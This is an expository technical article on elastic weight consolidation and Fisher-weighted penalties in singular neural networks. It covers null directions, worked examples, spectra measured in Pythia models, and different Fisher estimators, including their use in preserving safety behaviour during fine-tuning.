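# Fisher-weighted importance penalties in singular neural networks

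## The Fisher matrix, the penalty built on it, and singular models

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs suit a set of examples. Developers often train a finished model further on new examples, which they call fine-tuning, but this can damage abilities or habits the model already had. One remedy is a Fisher-weighted penalty, which adds a term to the training objective for every weight that moves away from its old value. The penalty is high for weights to which the outputs are sensitive and low for the others. The measure of sensitivity comes from the Fisher matrix, which is part of classical statistics. The matrix normally has an inverse in the models for which statisticians devised it, but often has none in neural networks. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded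 by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models whose Fisher matrix may lack an inverse.

### From the score to the change in outputs

Write θ for the whole vector of weights and p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to output y on input x. In a language model x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The log-likelihood of a pair (x, y) is log p_θ(y|x), and the usual training loss is its negative, averaged over the data. The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights:

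s(x, y) = ∇_θ log p_θ(y|x)

It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of that output rises as that weight increases.

If the model itself supplies the outputs, the score averages to zero. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever a small weight change adds to some outputs it takes from others. The size of the score does not average to zero, though, and the Fisher matrix records it:

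F = E_x E_{y∼p_θ(·|x)} [ s(x, y) s(x, y)ᵀ ]

The inputs come from the reference data and the outputs from the model. Many implementations use the dataset's labels instead of the model's outputs, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. The diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average squared score of weight i. More generally, for any direction v in weight space, vᵀFv is the average of (sᵀv)². Because vᵀFv is an average of squares, it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the score has no component along v for any input and output that can occur.

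The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Now change the weights from θ to θ + δ and expand KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+δ}) in powers of δ. The constant term is zero, because a distribution has no divergence from itself. The linear term is minus the average score, which is also zero. The quadratic term contains minus the average second derivative of the log-likelihood, and this equals F: the second derivative of log p is ∇²p/p − ssᵀ, and the first part averages to zero because, once again, probabilities sum to one. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) goes through the differentiation line by line. What remains is

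KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

with an error of third order in δ. The KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that its second-order term is the same whichever of the two distributions comes first.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and no otherwise. Its Fisher matrix is one number, the probability of yes times the probability of no. When yes and no are equally likely, that number is 0.25, so a step of 0.2 in θ should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005. The exact value is 0.00499. When the probability of yes is 99 per cent, the Fisher number is 0.0099, and the same step produces a divergence about 25 times smaller. The length of a step in weight space is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how much the output distribution changes. *Fisher-Orthogonal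 Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a step with a small Fisher norm, √(δᵀFδ), causes a small change in the output distribution whatever its ordinary length. This is true as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

### The penalty as a price on changed outputs

Let θ∗ be the reference weights, those of the model as it stood before the new training, and let L_B(θ) be the loss on the new task. To discourage changes in the old outputs, one can charge λ for each unit of KL divergence on the reference data. Near θ∗ the objective becomes

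L_B(θ) + (λ/2) (θ − θ∗)ᵀ F (θ − θ∗)

where F is the Fisher matrix at θ∗. The full matrix is far too large to store, since a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the diagonal, and its penalty is

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

The multiplier λ sets how much loss on the new task is worth how much change in the old outputs.

This derivation assumes only that the step is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold and that dropping the off-diagonal entries does no great harm. The reference weights θ∗ need not be an optimum, because a model's divergence from itself is zero however good or bad the model is. The penalty therefore preserves whatever the model did at θ∗, including its mistakes, but only on inputs like those in the reference data.

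The choice of matrix depends on what the penalty is meant to preserve. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from the requirement that the loss on each old example stay the same. To first order, a parameter change δ changes that loss by gᵀδ, where g is the loss gradient, so the average squared change is δᵀMδ, where M is the average of ggᵀ. For the usual log-likelihood loss, M is exactly the empirical Fisher. The resulting penalty has the same quadratic form as one built on the true Fisher, but it limits changes in the loss on the recorded answers rather than changes in the model's whole distribution over answers.

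### The penalty as an approximate posterior

EWC first appeared with a Bayesian argument. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, treated training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. With data D_A from a first task and D_B from a second, independent of each other once the weights are given, Bayes' rule yields

log p(θ|D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B|θ) + log p(θ|D_A) + constant

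The first term on the right is the log-likelihood on the new task. The second is the log of the posterior after task A. It contains all the information from the old data about the weights, so a network that kept it would no longer need the old data. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network.

The Laplace approximation replaces it with a parabola. Take θ∗ at a peak of p(θ|D_A), where the slope is zero, and match the curvature there:

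−log p(θ|D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ∗)ᵀ H (θ − θ∗) + constant

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explains the step from H, the matrix of second derivatives, to the Fisher matrix F. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is close to N_A F plus the curvature of the prior, where N_A is the number of examples in D_A. Leaving out the prior, dropping the off-diagonal entries, and replacing N_A with an adjustable λ recovers the EWC formula.

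Read as a log density, the parabola gives a Gaussian centred at θ∗ with the inverse of the curvature matrix as its covariance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021) explains this for beginners. This second route therefore needs more than the first. The reference weights must be an optimum, or a linear term would remain. The new training must stay where the log posterior is roughly a parabola. The matrix must also be invertible, because a direction with zero curvature would have infinite variance, and the result would not be a probability distribution.

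Huszár's version partly solves the last problem by keeping the prior, which adds the same positive constant to every diagonal entry and makes the matrix invertible again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues leave the prior out. Even with the prior, the protection along a direction of zero curvature comes entirely from the constant, which carries no information about the old task. The problem is also easy to overlook because EWC never computes an inverse, so it runs without error on a singular matrix.

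Huszár objected mainly to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' suggestion that a third task could bring a second penalty, centred on the weights after task B, alongside the first. The first penalty has already pulled those weights towards θ∗, so using both penalties counts the data from task A twice. Applying the Laplace approximation consistently gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher matrices added together. This matters for any model that is fine-tuned several times.

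### What EWC was for, and three later uses

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Training on the second task without a penalty ruined performance on the first. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the damage but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With each weight's penalty scaled by its Fisher information, the network learned the second task and still performed well on the first.

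They then trained a single agent on sets of ten Atari games, with the score on each game capped at 1, for human-level play, so the maximum total was ten. Without the penalty, the total stayed below one. With the penalty, the agent learned to play several games but scored lower than ten separate networks each trained on one game. The evidence that the scores are a good ranking of weights is therefore fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that the penalty captures everything the old task depends on.

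Researchers have used the same Fisher-based penalty in three ways with language models. In the first, they take a model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it for another purpose, such as medical questions or programming. They compute a safety Fisher, which is a Fisher matrix on harmful requests paired with refusals or on other examples of safe behaviour, and penalise changes to the weights that matter for those examples. In the second, they train the model for safety, compute the Fisher matrix on ordinary tasks, and use the penalty to preserve the model's capabilities.

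The third use is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from the start. Unlearning methods use Fisher scores to choose which weights to alter. Natural candidates are weights with a high score on the forget set (the data whose influence is to be removed) and a low score on the retain set (the data on which performance should be preserved). A low score on the retain set is taken to mean that altering the weight will do no harm, and preservation penalties let low-scoring weights move for the same reason. Misleading low scores would therefore be a problem for all three uses.

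### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different output distributions and its Fisher matrix F is positive definite, meaning that vᵀFv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. A Fisher matrix is positive definite exactly when it is invertible. A model that fails either condition is singular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) take these definitions from Watanabe in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) use them in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also applies the terms to a single setting of the weights: a model is regular at θ if its Fisher matrix is positive definite there, and singular at θ otherwise. This local definition is the one that matters for a penalty, because the penalty uses the Fisher matrix only at θ∗.

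A network with one hidden unit is enough to show how the conditions fail. Let it compute

f(x) = a · max(bx, 0)

where the function max(u, 0) is the common activation known as ReLU. Take a = 2 and b = 3. For positive x the output is 6x, and for negative x it is zero. Halve a and double b, and the output is still 6x. Any positive rescaling of b, with the opposite rescaling of a, leaves the function alone, so the weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (4, 1.5) all lie on one smooth curve of identical networks.

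Moving along that curve from (2, 3), one sets off in the direction v = (−2, 3). The output does not change at any input, so the score has no component along v, and vᵀFv = 0. The matrix confirms it. If the model's answer is f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance one, F is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, which works out as

F = m × [[9, 6], [6, 4]]

with m the average of x² when negative inputs count as zero. The determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0, and F times v is the zero vector. A direction like v, to which the Fisher matrix assigns no cost, is a null direction. (The diagonal entries, 9m and 4m, are both positive, so EWC in its usual diagonal form does charge for movement along v. What compression does to null directions is a question of its own.)

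Murfet and colleagues prove more generally that, in any ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, every hidden unit with a nonzero incoming weight or bias supplies such a direction. The Fisher matrix is therefore degenerate at all but trivial settings of the weights. They conclude that a Laplace approximation at weights that fit the truth exactly is invalid for these networks. In their experiments with small networks, predictions from a Laplace approximation had errors at least ten times those of the other methods they compared. EWC does not use the Gaussian to make predictions, so this result counts against the Bayesian derivation of the penalty more than against the penalty itself.

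Permutation works differently because it jumps between separate points in weight space. With a second hidden unit, the model is f(x) = a₁ max(b₁x, 0) + a₂ max(b₂x, 0). Swapping the two units, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, only changes the order of the sum. The two weight settings therefore give the same function, which is enough to make the model singular. In general, though, the swap does not create a continuous path of equivalent weights between them, so it does not give the Fisher matrix a zero eigenvalue. The swapped copy therefore has no effect on a penalty computed at θ∗.

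Networks with tanh, a smooth activation, show the difference because they lack the rescaling symmetry. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), for almost every setting of the weights in a tanh network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the only other settings that compute the same function are isolated ones, reached by swapping units or flipping the signs of a unit's weights. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives the same uniqueness result for several inputs and outputs. The condition is that the network is irreducible, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, cite a 1996 result that irreducibility also guarantees a positive definite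 Fisher matrix if the input density is positive everywhere. A tanh network is therefore a singular model whose Fisher matrix has no null directions for most settings of the weights.

The Fisher matrix becomes singular where the network has redundant weights. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can rise as the other falls without changing the network's output. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. Chatterjee and Sudijono work through a single sigmoid unit with an added constant, g + a·σ(c + bx), where σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When b = 0, the unit outputs the same number for every input, so a change in a can cancel a change in g, and the Fisher matrix has no inverse. Logistic regression, which uses the same formula without g and a, has an invertible Fisher matrix as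 long as the input varies. *Dead Directions* (2026) gives a general geometric description, in which the Fisher matrix loses rank along the set of weights that fit the data distribution exactly.

Some null directions come only from rescaling a unit, which leaves the network's function unchanged. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet grants that this symmetry is boring on its own, but says that the interesting degeneracy varies from one solution to another. Degeneracy lowers the learning coefficient, whose local version is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In a small experiment, Murfet and colleagues studied a ReLU network with 21 weights and five hidden units, where the five rescalings leave 16 weights that count. If rescaling were the only degeneracy, the learning coefficient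 would be half that number, or 8, but they estimated it at about 0.56. The loss near the best weights was therefore far from quadratic, even after accounting for the symmetry.

A large enough step along a null direction can still change the network's output. In the one-unit network, the full Fisher matrix at (2, 3) gives a straight step of (−2, 3) zero penalty, but the step ends at (0, 6), where the output is zero for every input. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found something similar when they added noise to the weights of an agent trained on the game Breakout. Noise confined to weights that were irrelevant according to their Fisher estimate should have had no effect, but it hurt the score as much as noise spread in inverse proportion to the Fisher values. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

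## What a degenerate Fisher matrix protects and what it leaves free

The full Fisher penalty limits how far a model's outputs move on the reference data, to leading order and near the reference weights. A short argument turns this into a number. Suppose training on the new task ends at θ∗ + δ with a total objective no higher than at the start, when the penalty was zero. The penalty then cannot exceed the fall in the new task's loss, so

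½ δᵀFδ ≤ [L_B(θ∗) − L_B(θ∗ + δ)] / λ

If the new loss falls by 0.5 and λ is 10, the quadratic estimate of the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs is at most 0.05. This estimate omits the third-order remainder.

Raising λ shrinks the estimate but does not necessarily shrink the remainder, because δ can grow along a null direction of the Fisher matrix without increasing the penalty, whatever λ is. The bound also applies only to the average divergence, which can be 0.01 over 1,000 prompts even if the divergence is 10 on one prompt and zero on the rest.

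### A model with two weights

Let a model predict y = abx plus Gaussian noise of variance one, with weights a and b and inputs whose mean square is one. Only the product ab affects the output. The KL divergence between the models at (a, b) and (a′, b′) is exactly ½(a′b′ − ab)², and the Fisher matrix is

F = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]]

Suppose the true product is 1 and the reference weights are (1, 1). Then the Fisher matrix is F = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0 and null direction (1, −1). If δa and δb are the changes in the two weights, the full penalty with λ = 1 is ½(δa + δb)².

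Moving to (2, ½) keeps the product at 1, so the loss does not rise, but the penalty is ½(1 − ½)² = 0.125. The Fisher matrix at the new point is [[¼, 1], [1, 4]]. Its top eigenvalue is 4.25 instead of 2, and the corresponding eigenvector has turned by about 31 degrees, from (1, 1) to (1, 4). The null direction has turned with it. A penalty that keeps using the old matrix therefore penalizes the wrong direction, with the wrong weight.

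The opposite error, failing to penalize changes that raise the loss, is worse. The penalty is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 2, but the equivalent weights lie on the curve ab = 1, which touches that line only at (1, 1). A step along the line to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product ab to 1 − t² and raises the loss by t⁴/2.

| Reference weights | New weights | Full penalty, λ = 1 | Actual rise in loss |
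|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| (1, 1) | (2, ½) | 0.125 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.031 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

If we add a second task with loss ½(a − 2)², which depends only on a, the weights (2, ½) would solve both tasks perfectly. But with the fixed penalty, the minimum of the combined objective is at (2, 0), where the new loss and the penalty are both zero and the network no longer computes the old function. This holds for every positive λ, so a stronger penalty does not help. If the second task's target is a = 1.1 instead, the minimum is at (1.1, 0.9), and the old loss rises by only 0.00005.

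The last two rows of the table cover a different case, in which the true product is 0 and the reference weights are (0, 0). Every entry of F is zero, so all movement is free, even though moving to (1, 1) raises the loss by ½. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to singular learning theory, points out that counting effective parameters by the rank of the matrix would be misleading in a case like this. The count would be zero, as if the loss were flat everywhere.

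A result by Larsson (2026) makes it unsafe to assume that training rarely stops at points as special as (0, 0). *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit where the loss holds the weights to its zero set. For the loss a²b², which is zero on both axes, a heuristic calculation suggests that the weights wander along one axis until they reach the origin, where they stay. More generally, the limiting motion tends towards the more degenerate parts of the zero set. Larsson leaves open a full proof that the noisy process converges to this limit, and the noise in ordinary training is not equal in every direction.

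### Four kinds of unpriced movement

Moving between equivalent weights is harmless, as when a and b change along the curve ab = 1 and the model stays the same. If F has the same rank everywhere near θ∗, then by a standard theorem of calculus the null directions are the tangents of a smooth surface on which no reference output changes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, prove that under this condition the local learning coefficient is half the rank. The two-weight model meets the condition near (1, 1), where the rank is one at every nearby point. It does not meet the condition at (0, 0), where the rank is zero but is one everywhere else. Checking the condition therefore requires knowing the rank at nearby points as well as at θ∗.

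A second kind of movement does change the outputs, but so slowly at first that the second derivative of the KL divergence is zero. Along a null direction the outputs have no first-order response, so a small step of length t changes them by an amount proportional to t² at most. The KL divergence grows as the square of that change, so as t⁴ or a higher power. Starting from (0, 0), raising both weights by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.00005, and raising both by 1 produces 0.5. A step ten times as long therefore does ten thousand times the damage, and a developer who checks only after small updates would have little warning.

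The outputs can also become sensitive to a weight after the weights have moved. For example, suppose a ReLU unit computes max(x − c, 0), with c = 2 and every reference input below 1. Small changes in c have no effect, so the Fisher entry for c and all the higher derivatives are zero. Once c falls below the largest reference input, the unit switches on and the outputs begin to change. The same thing happens more gradually in the two-weight model. Starting from (0, 0), raising a to 1 doesn't change the outputs, but it makes them sensitive to b, and the Fisher matrix computed at (0, 0) still doesn't penalize changes in b.

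Even when the Fisher matrix is invertible, the penalty can miss the effect of changing two parameters together. Ji and colleagues construct a family of models with eight outputs and two parameters, a and b. Both parameters start at zero, where the outputs are equally likely. Each parameter shifts the log-odds of the outputs by itself, and a further term, κab, shifts them only when both parameters are nonzero. The Fisher matrix at the start is the identity for every κ, so the penalty for moving both parameters to 1 is always 1. The true divergence, however, is 0.87 when κ = 0 and 3.18 when κ = 3.

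Ji and colleagues measured how far sensitivity drifted during the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 released training checkpoints. They computed the Fisher trace, the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a task of closing nested brackets. The trace fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and then rose again. In the first feed-forward block, it tripled between step 32,000 and the final step, 143,000.

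Much of this drift came from changes to weights elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues attributed 44 per cent of the change in a component's trace to weights later in the network, 35 per cent to earlier weights and 21 per cent to the component's own. A weight can therefore become important without changing. Pretraining moves the weights much further than a typical fine-tuning run, so these figures show that importance scores go out of date, but not how quickly this happens in fine-tuning.

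The remaining kind leaves every reference output as it was and changes the model only on other inputs. In the regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose x₂ is zero throughout the reference data. The weight w₂ can then take any value without changing a reference output, so a zero penalty is correct for those data. But changing w₂ changes the model's output on any input where x₂ is not zero. Collecting more reference data in which x₂ is zero would not help. As Ji and colleagues note, giving the same inputs different (but bounded) relative weights leaves the constraints in place, whereas adding or removing kinds of input can add or remove constraints.

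Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, give a rough count of the flat and curved directions in the weight space of one small network. They trained a ReLU classifier with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and compared it with a copy that had no ReLUs in its hidden layers. In this linear copy, 383,232 independent directions, or 93 per cent, change no output on any input. Another 26,748 change the outputs only in response to image features that hardly vary in the data and that the comparison treats as absent. The remaining 900 directions have substantial curvature.

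Most unpenalized movement in the linear copy is therefore harmless. But directions that affect only unfamiliar inputs outnumber the penalized ones by about thirty to one. The census cannot include the other two kinds of harmful movement because it uses only first derivatives at a single point.

### Exact zeros, small eigenvalues and small samples

The ReLU network has far fewer exact null directions than its linear copy. Kühn and Rosenow studied this difference in a smaller network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, 3 outputs and 460 weights. Without a nonlinearity, 400 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, because the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. Kühn and Rosenow then gradually increased the strength ε of the ReLU from 0 to 1. Twenty eigenvalues stayed at zero, one for the rescaling of each hidden unit. Nearly all the others became small positive eigenvalues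 that grew as ε², and three joined the 60 large ones.

Rescaling gives the Fisher matrix F null directions whether or not training has reached an optimum, but the Hessian of the loss has the matching zeros only where the gradient vanishes. This is a reason to prefer the Fisher matrix when the reference weights are not at a minimum, as is usually the case for a deployed model.

An eigenvalue of exactly zero affects the penalty differently from a tiny positive one. A step of length t along a direction with eigenvalue μ has a penalty of ½λμt². If μ is one millionth, setting λ to one million gives that direction an ordinary penalty of ½t², although it almost prevents movement along directions with large eigenvalues. If μ is exactly zero, the penalty is zero for every λ. A tiny positive eigenvalue also means that moving along the direction changes the reference outputs, and a large enough step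 will make that change visible.

Some zero eigenvalues appear only because the Fisher matrix was estimated from too few examples. An empirical Fisher from N gradients is an average of N outer products, each of rank one, so its rank is at most N. If a developer computes one gradient for each of 1,000 refusals in a model with seven billion weights, the resulting penalty constrains at most 1,000 independent directions and leaves at least 6,999,999,000 free. The same limit applies if the developer samples one output per input from the model.

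Averaging over every possible output raises the limit on rank but does not remove it. With C possible outputs, each input can contribute up to C − 1 independent directions, because the probabilities must sum to one. For 1,000 token positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum rank is about 50 million, less than 1 per cent of seven billion. Keeping only the diagonal can hide this low rank, since a single gradient may give every weight a positive score.

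A Fisher matrix estimated from a sample can have zeros that the matrix for the whole data distribution does not. In the regression with two inputs, let x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance one. The population Fisher matrix is the identity, so both weights matter equally. If the only sampled input is (1, 0), the estimate is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and w₂ appears to be free. A second example would almost certainly correct this error. In a large network, symmetries, weak sensitivities and gaps in the sample all contribute to the null space of the estimate, and the eigenvalues do not distinguish between them.

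### Spectra of large networks

Researchers usually describe a neural network's curvature as having many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises experiments that found this pattern, and others in which the gradients lay mostly along the outlier directions. These results suggest a clear division between a few directions that matter and many that do not.

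The most detailed recent measurements make that division less clear. In November 2026 Ji and colleagues published estimates of the Fisher spectrum for all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. An attention head in this model has about 2.1 million weights and a feed-forward block about 33.6 million. Ji and colleagues compare each altered model with the checkpoint's own predictions, so their matrix is the true Fisher matrix for the bracket task, restricted to one component at a time.

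The measured eigenvalue spectrum had no gap. Over the range examined most closely, lowering the threshold for a significant eigenvalue by a factor of 100 increased the number of directions above it roughly fifteenfold. There is therefore no natural threshold separating protected directions from free ones. In a penalty, the choice of λ and the length of training determine in practice where protection fades out. The evidence comes from one model and one synthetic task, and leaves out the interactions between components.

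The spectra available for much larger models are of the Hessian. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated one for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using short passages from Wikipedia, and found very large negative eigenvalues. A Fisher matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the two matrices differ greatly for this model and text. The Bayesian derivation of the penalty also requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, and the negative eigenvalues mean that they are not at one for that text.

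This estimate reveals little about null directions. It uses ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the largest and smallest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix. Ten steps cannot resolve billions of eigenvalues near zero, and numerical error would obscure them anyway. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of one matrix-vector product at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training.

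The much smaller Pythia-160M did have isolated outliers, and using 30 times as much data hardly changed its spectrum. A modest sample may therefore be enough to estimate the steepest directions, where the penalty already works. This does not show that the same sample correctly identifies the free directions.

### Why the Laplace approximation fails along a valley

If we ignore sampling noise, the two-weight model with a true product of 1 has a likelihood, relative to its peak, of exp(−n(ab − 1)²/2) after n examples. The likelihood is at its peak everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the posterior forms a curved ridge whose height varies only with the prior.

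The Laplace approximation would replace this ridge with a Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and covariance F⁻¹/n, but F⁻¹ does not exist. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* identifies the same failure in the derivation of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models.

Adding a constant to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix makes it invertible, but the Gaussian still concentrates in the wrong place. With a constant of 1 and n = 100, the Gaussian at (2, 0) has 37 per cent of its peak height, although the likelihood there is only e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², of its peak. At (2, ½) the likelihood is at its peak, but the Gaussian has fallen to about two millionths of its own. More data make the mismatch worse, because the Gaussian narrows towards the straight line a + b = 2 while the true posterior narrows towards the curve ab = 1.

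The problem here is partly the choice of coordinates. If we describe the model by the product c = ab and a second coordinate for position along the valley, the likelihood depends only on c and is exactly Gaussian in it. We can then drop the second coordinate and treat the model as regular. This requires knowing the valley's shape, which nobody knows for a large network.

Even that repair fails at the origin when the true product is 0. The posterior forms a cross along the two axes, and no smooth change of coordinates turns a cross into a single valley. Its total mass shrinks like (log n)/√n, rather than the 1/n of a regular model with two weights. Lau and colleagues state more generally that a neural network's population loss is not locally quadratic near its minima, so the classical volume formula does not apply.

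These errors also matter for training, because wherever the Gaussian gives a bad point high density, the matching penalty for moving the weights there is small.

### Whether a local quadratic is enough

One defense of the penalty is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and the quadratic is accurate over small distances. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) make the underlying assumption explicit in *Local vs Global Continual Learning*. They class EWC as a local method, meaning one that approximates an old task's loss using information about the weights that solved it. Such a method works only while the weights stay where all its approximations are accurate.

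Within that region, they prove that the best update for the next task lies in the null space of the old tasks' average Hessian. The proof assumes that each task's solution is a local minimum, that the quadratic approximation holds and that nothing has been forgotten so far. On this account, a network can learn something new without losing what it knows by moving along null directions. EWC is a soft version of this rule because it allows some movement in penalized directions if that improves the new task enough.

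This holds in the two-weight model for short steps. A null step with t = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005, too little to concern most developers. Ji and colleagues found similarly good agreement in Pythia-1B when they moved the weights of one component in random directions. The median discrepancy between the actual divergence and the Fisher estimate was 0.04 per cent when the typical change was 2.5 per cent of the usual weight size, 0.65 per cent when it was 10 per cent, and 9.8 per cent when it was 40 per cent.

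Random directions are a lenient test, though. In a space of millions of dimensions, a random step has a small component along every steep direction, and these components dominate the average divergence. The result shows that the quadratic predicts the damage from movement in penalized directions well. Along an exact null direction, the Fisher estimate is zero, so any damage is an infinite relative error. Steps in penalized training aren't random either, because the penalty suppresses movement in penalized directions and leaves updates from the new task unrestricted in the others.

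Lanzillotta and colleagues ran a related check on image classifiers. They moved away from each trained solution along the ten steepest directions and compared the rise in loss with that along random directions. The steep directions remained steeper over a wide range of distances, so they concluded that the quadratic approximation is reasonably accurate in a large neighbourhood. But a direction can stay steeper than average far beyond the distance at which the approximation correctly predicts the size of the rise. The check also doesn't cover the null space, where the updates would go according to their theorem.

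Their main experiment varied the learning rate, since a higher rate carries the weights further from the old solution. On a sequence of tasks with rotated handwritten digits, EWC's accuracy on old tasks dropped by 15.4 percentage points at the lowest rate tested and 22.6 at the highest. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of images, the drop rose from 39.3 to 58.8 points. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, where the drop was 32.6 points at the lowest rate and 43.6 at the highest, but 28.7 at the second highest, with a very wide spread between runs. Overall, the results support the idea that EWC works better when the weights stay close to the old solution.

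Lanzillotta and colleagues also show that a low learning rate is not enough to prevent forgetting. At the lowest rate on CIFAR-10, replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, lost 10.4 points, about a third of EWC's loss. EWC's diagonal compression may explain part of its loss, but not all of it. They also tested orthogonal gradient descent, which stores output gradients from old tasks and blocks any step along them. It uses whole gradient directions rather than a diagonal, and by their theorem it should forget nothing while the quadratic approximation holds, yet it lost 27.3 points at the same rate. One likely reason is that it can block only as many directions as it has stored gradients.

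A local quadratic approximation is therefore enough if something else keeps the weights close to where the Fisher matrix was computed. The Fisher penalty does not restrict movement along the matrix's null directions, so this requires a low learning rate, a short training run or an additional penalty on all movement. One could also recompute the Fisher matrix during training. *Calibrating your confidence* notes that theory guarantees constant curvature only for idealised networks of infinite width; in other networks, the matrix has to be updated as the weights change.

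Recomputing the Fisher matrix works well in the two-weight model. Going from a = 1 to a = 2 in one step along the original null direction destroys the old function and gives a loss of 0.5. Ten smaller steps, each along the null direction at the current weights, reach a = 2 with the product still at 0.95 and a loss of only 0.0013. The smaller steps require nine more Fisher matrices, and the developer must still have the reference inputs to compute them.

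## True, sampled and empirical Fisher

Developers have to estimate the Fisher matrix from a finite set of reference inputs and choose which outputs to take gradients for. Papers that use EWC rarely describe this choice. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), van de Ven found that the versions in public code differ slightly in how well they protect old tasks and by orders of magnitude in scale.

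### Formulas, and when they agree

Let sᵢ(x, y) be the score for weight i at the reference weights, and let the reference data be N inputs xₙ with labels yₙ. Four estimates of the diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ are in use:

Exact: (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y|xₙ) sᵢ(xₙ, y)²

Sampled: (1/N) Σₙ sᵢ(xₙ, ŷₙ)², with each ŷₙ drawn from p(·|xₙ)

Empirical: (1/N) Σₙ sᵢ(xₙ, yₙ)²

Batched: (1/K) Σ_B [ Σₙ∈B sᵢ(xₙ, yₙ) ]², over K batches B

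The first three extend to the full matrix if one replaces the square with the outer product of the score vector.

The exact version averages over every output the model could give, weighted by the model's probabilities, though the inputs are still a sample. It needs a gradient for every possible output of every input, which is practical with two classes but not with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The sampled version draws one output per input from the model, so it needs one gradient per input, and its average over repeated draws equals the exact value. The empirical version also needs one gradient per input, but it uses the label in the dataset.

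With enough draws, the sampled Fisher agrees with the exact Fisher for any model. The empirical Fisher agrees with them only if the dataset's labels look like draws from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that this requires some setting of the weights to reproduce the true distribution of labels for each input, and enough data for training to find that setting. The name "empirical Fisher" is misleading because it suggests a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, which would need labels drawn from the model rather than taken from the dataset.

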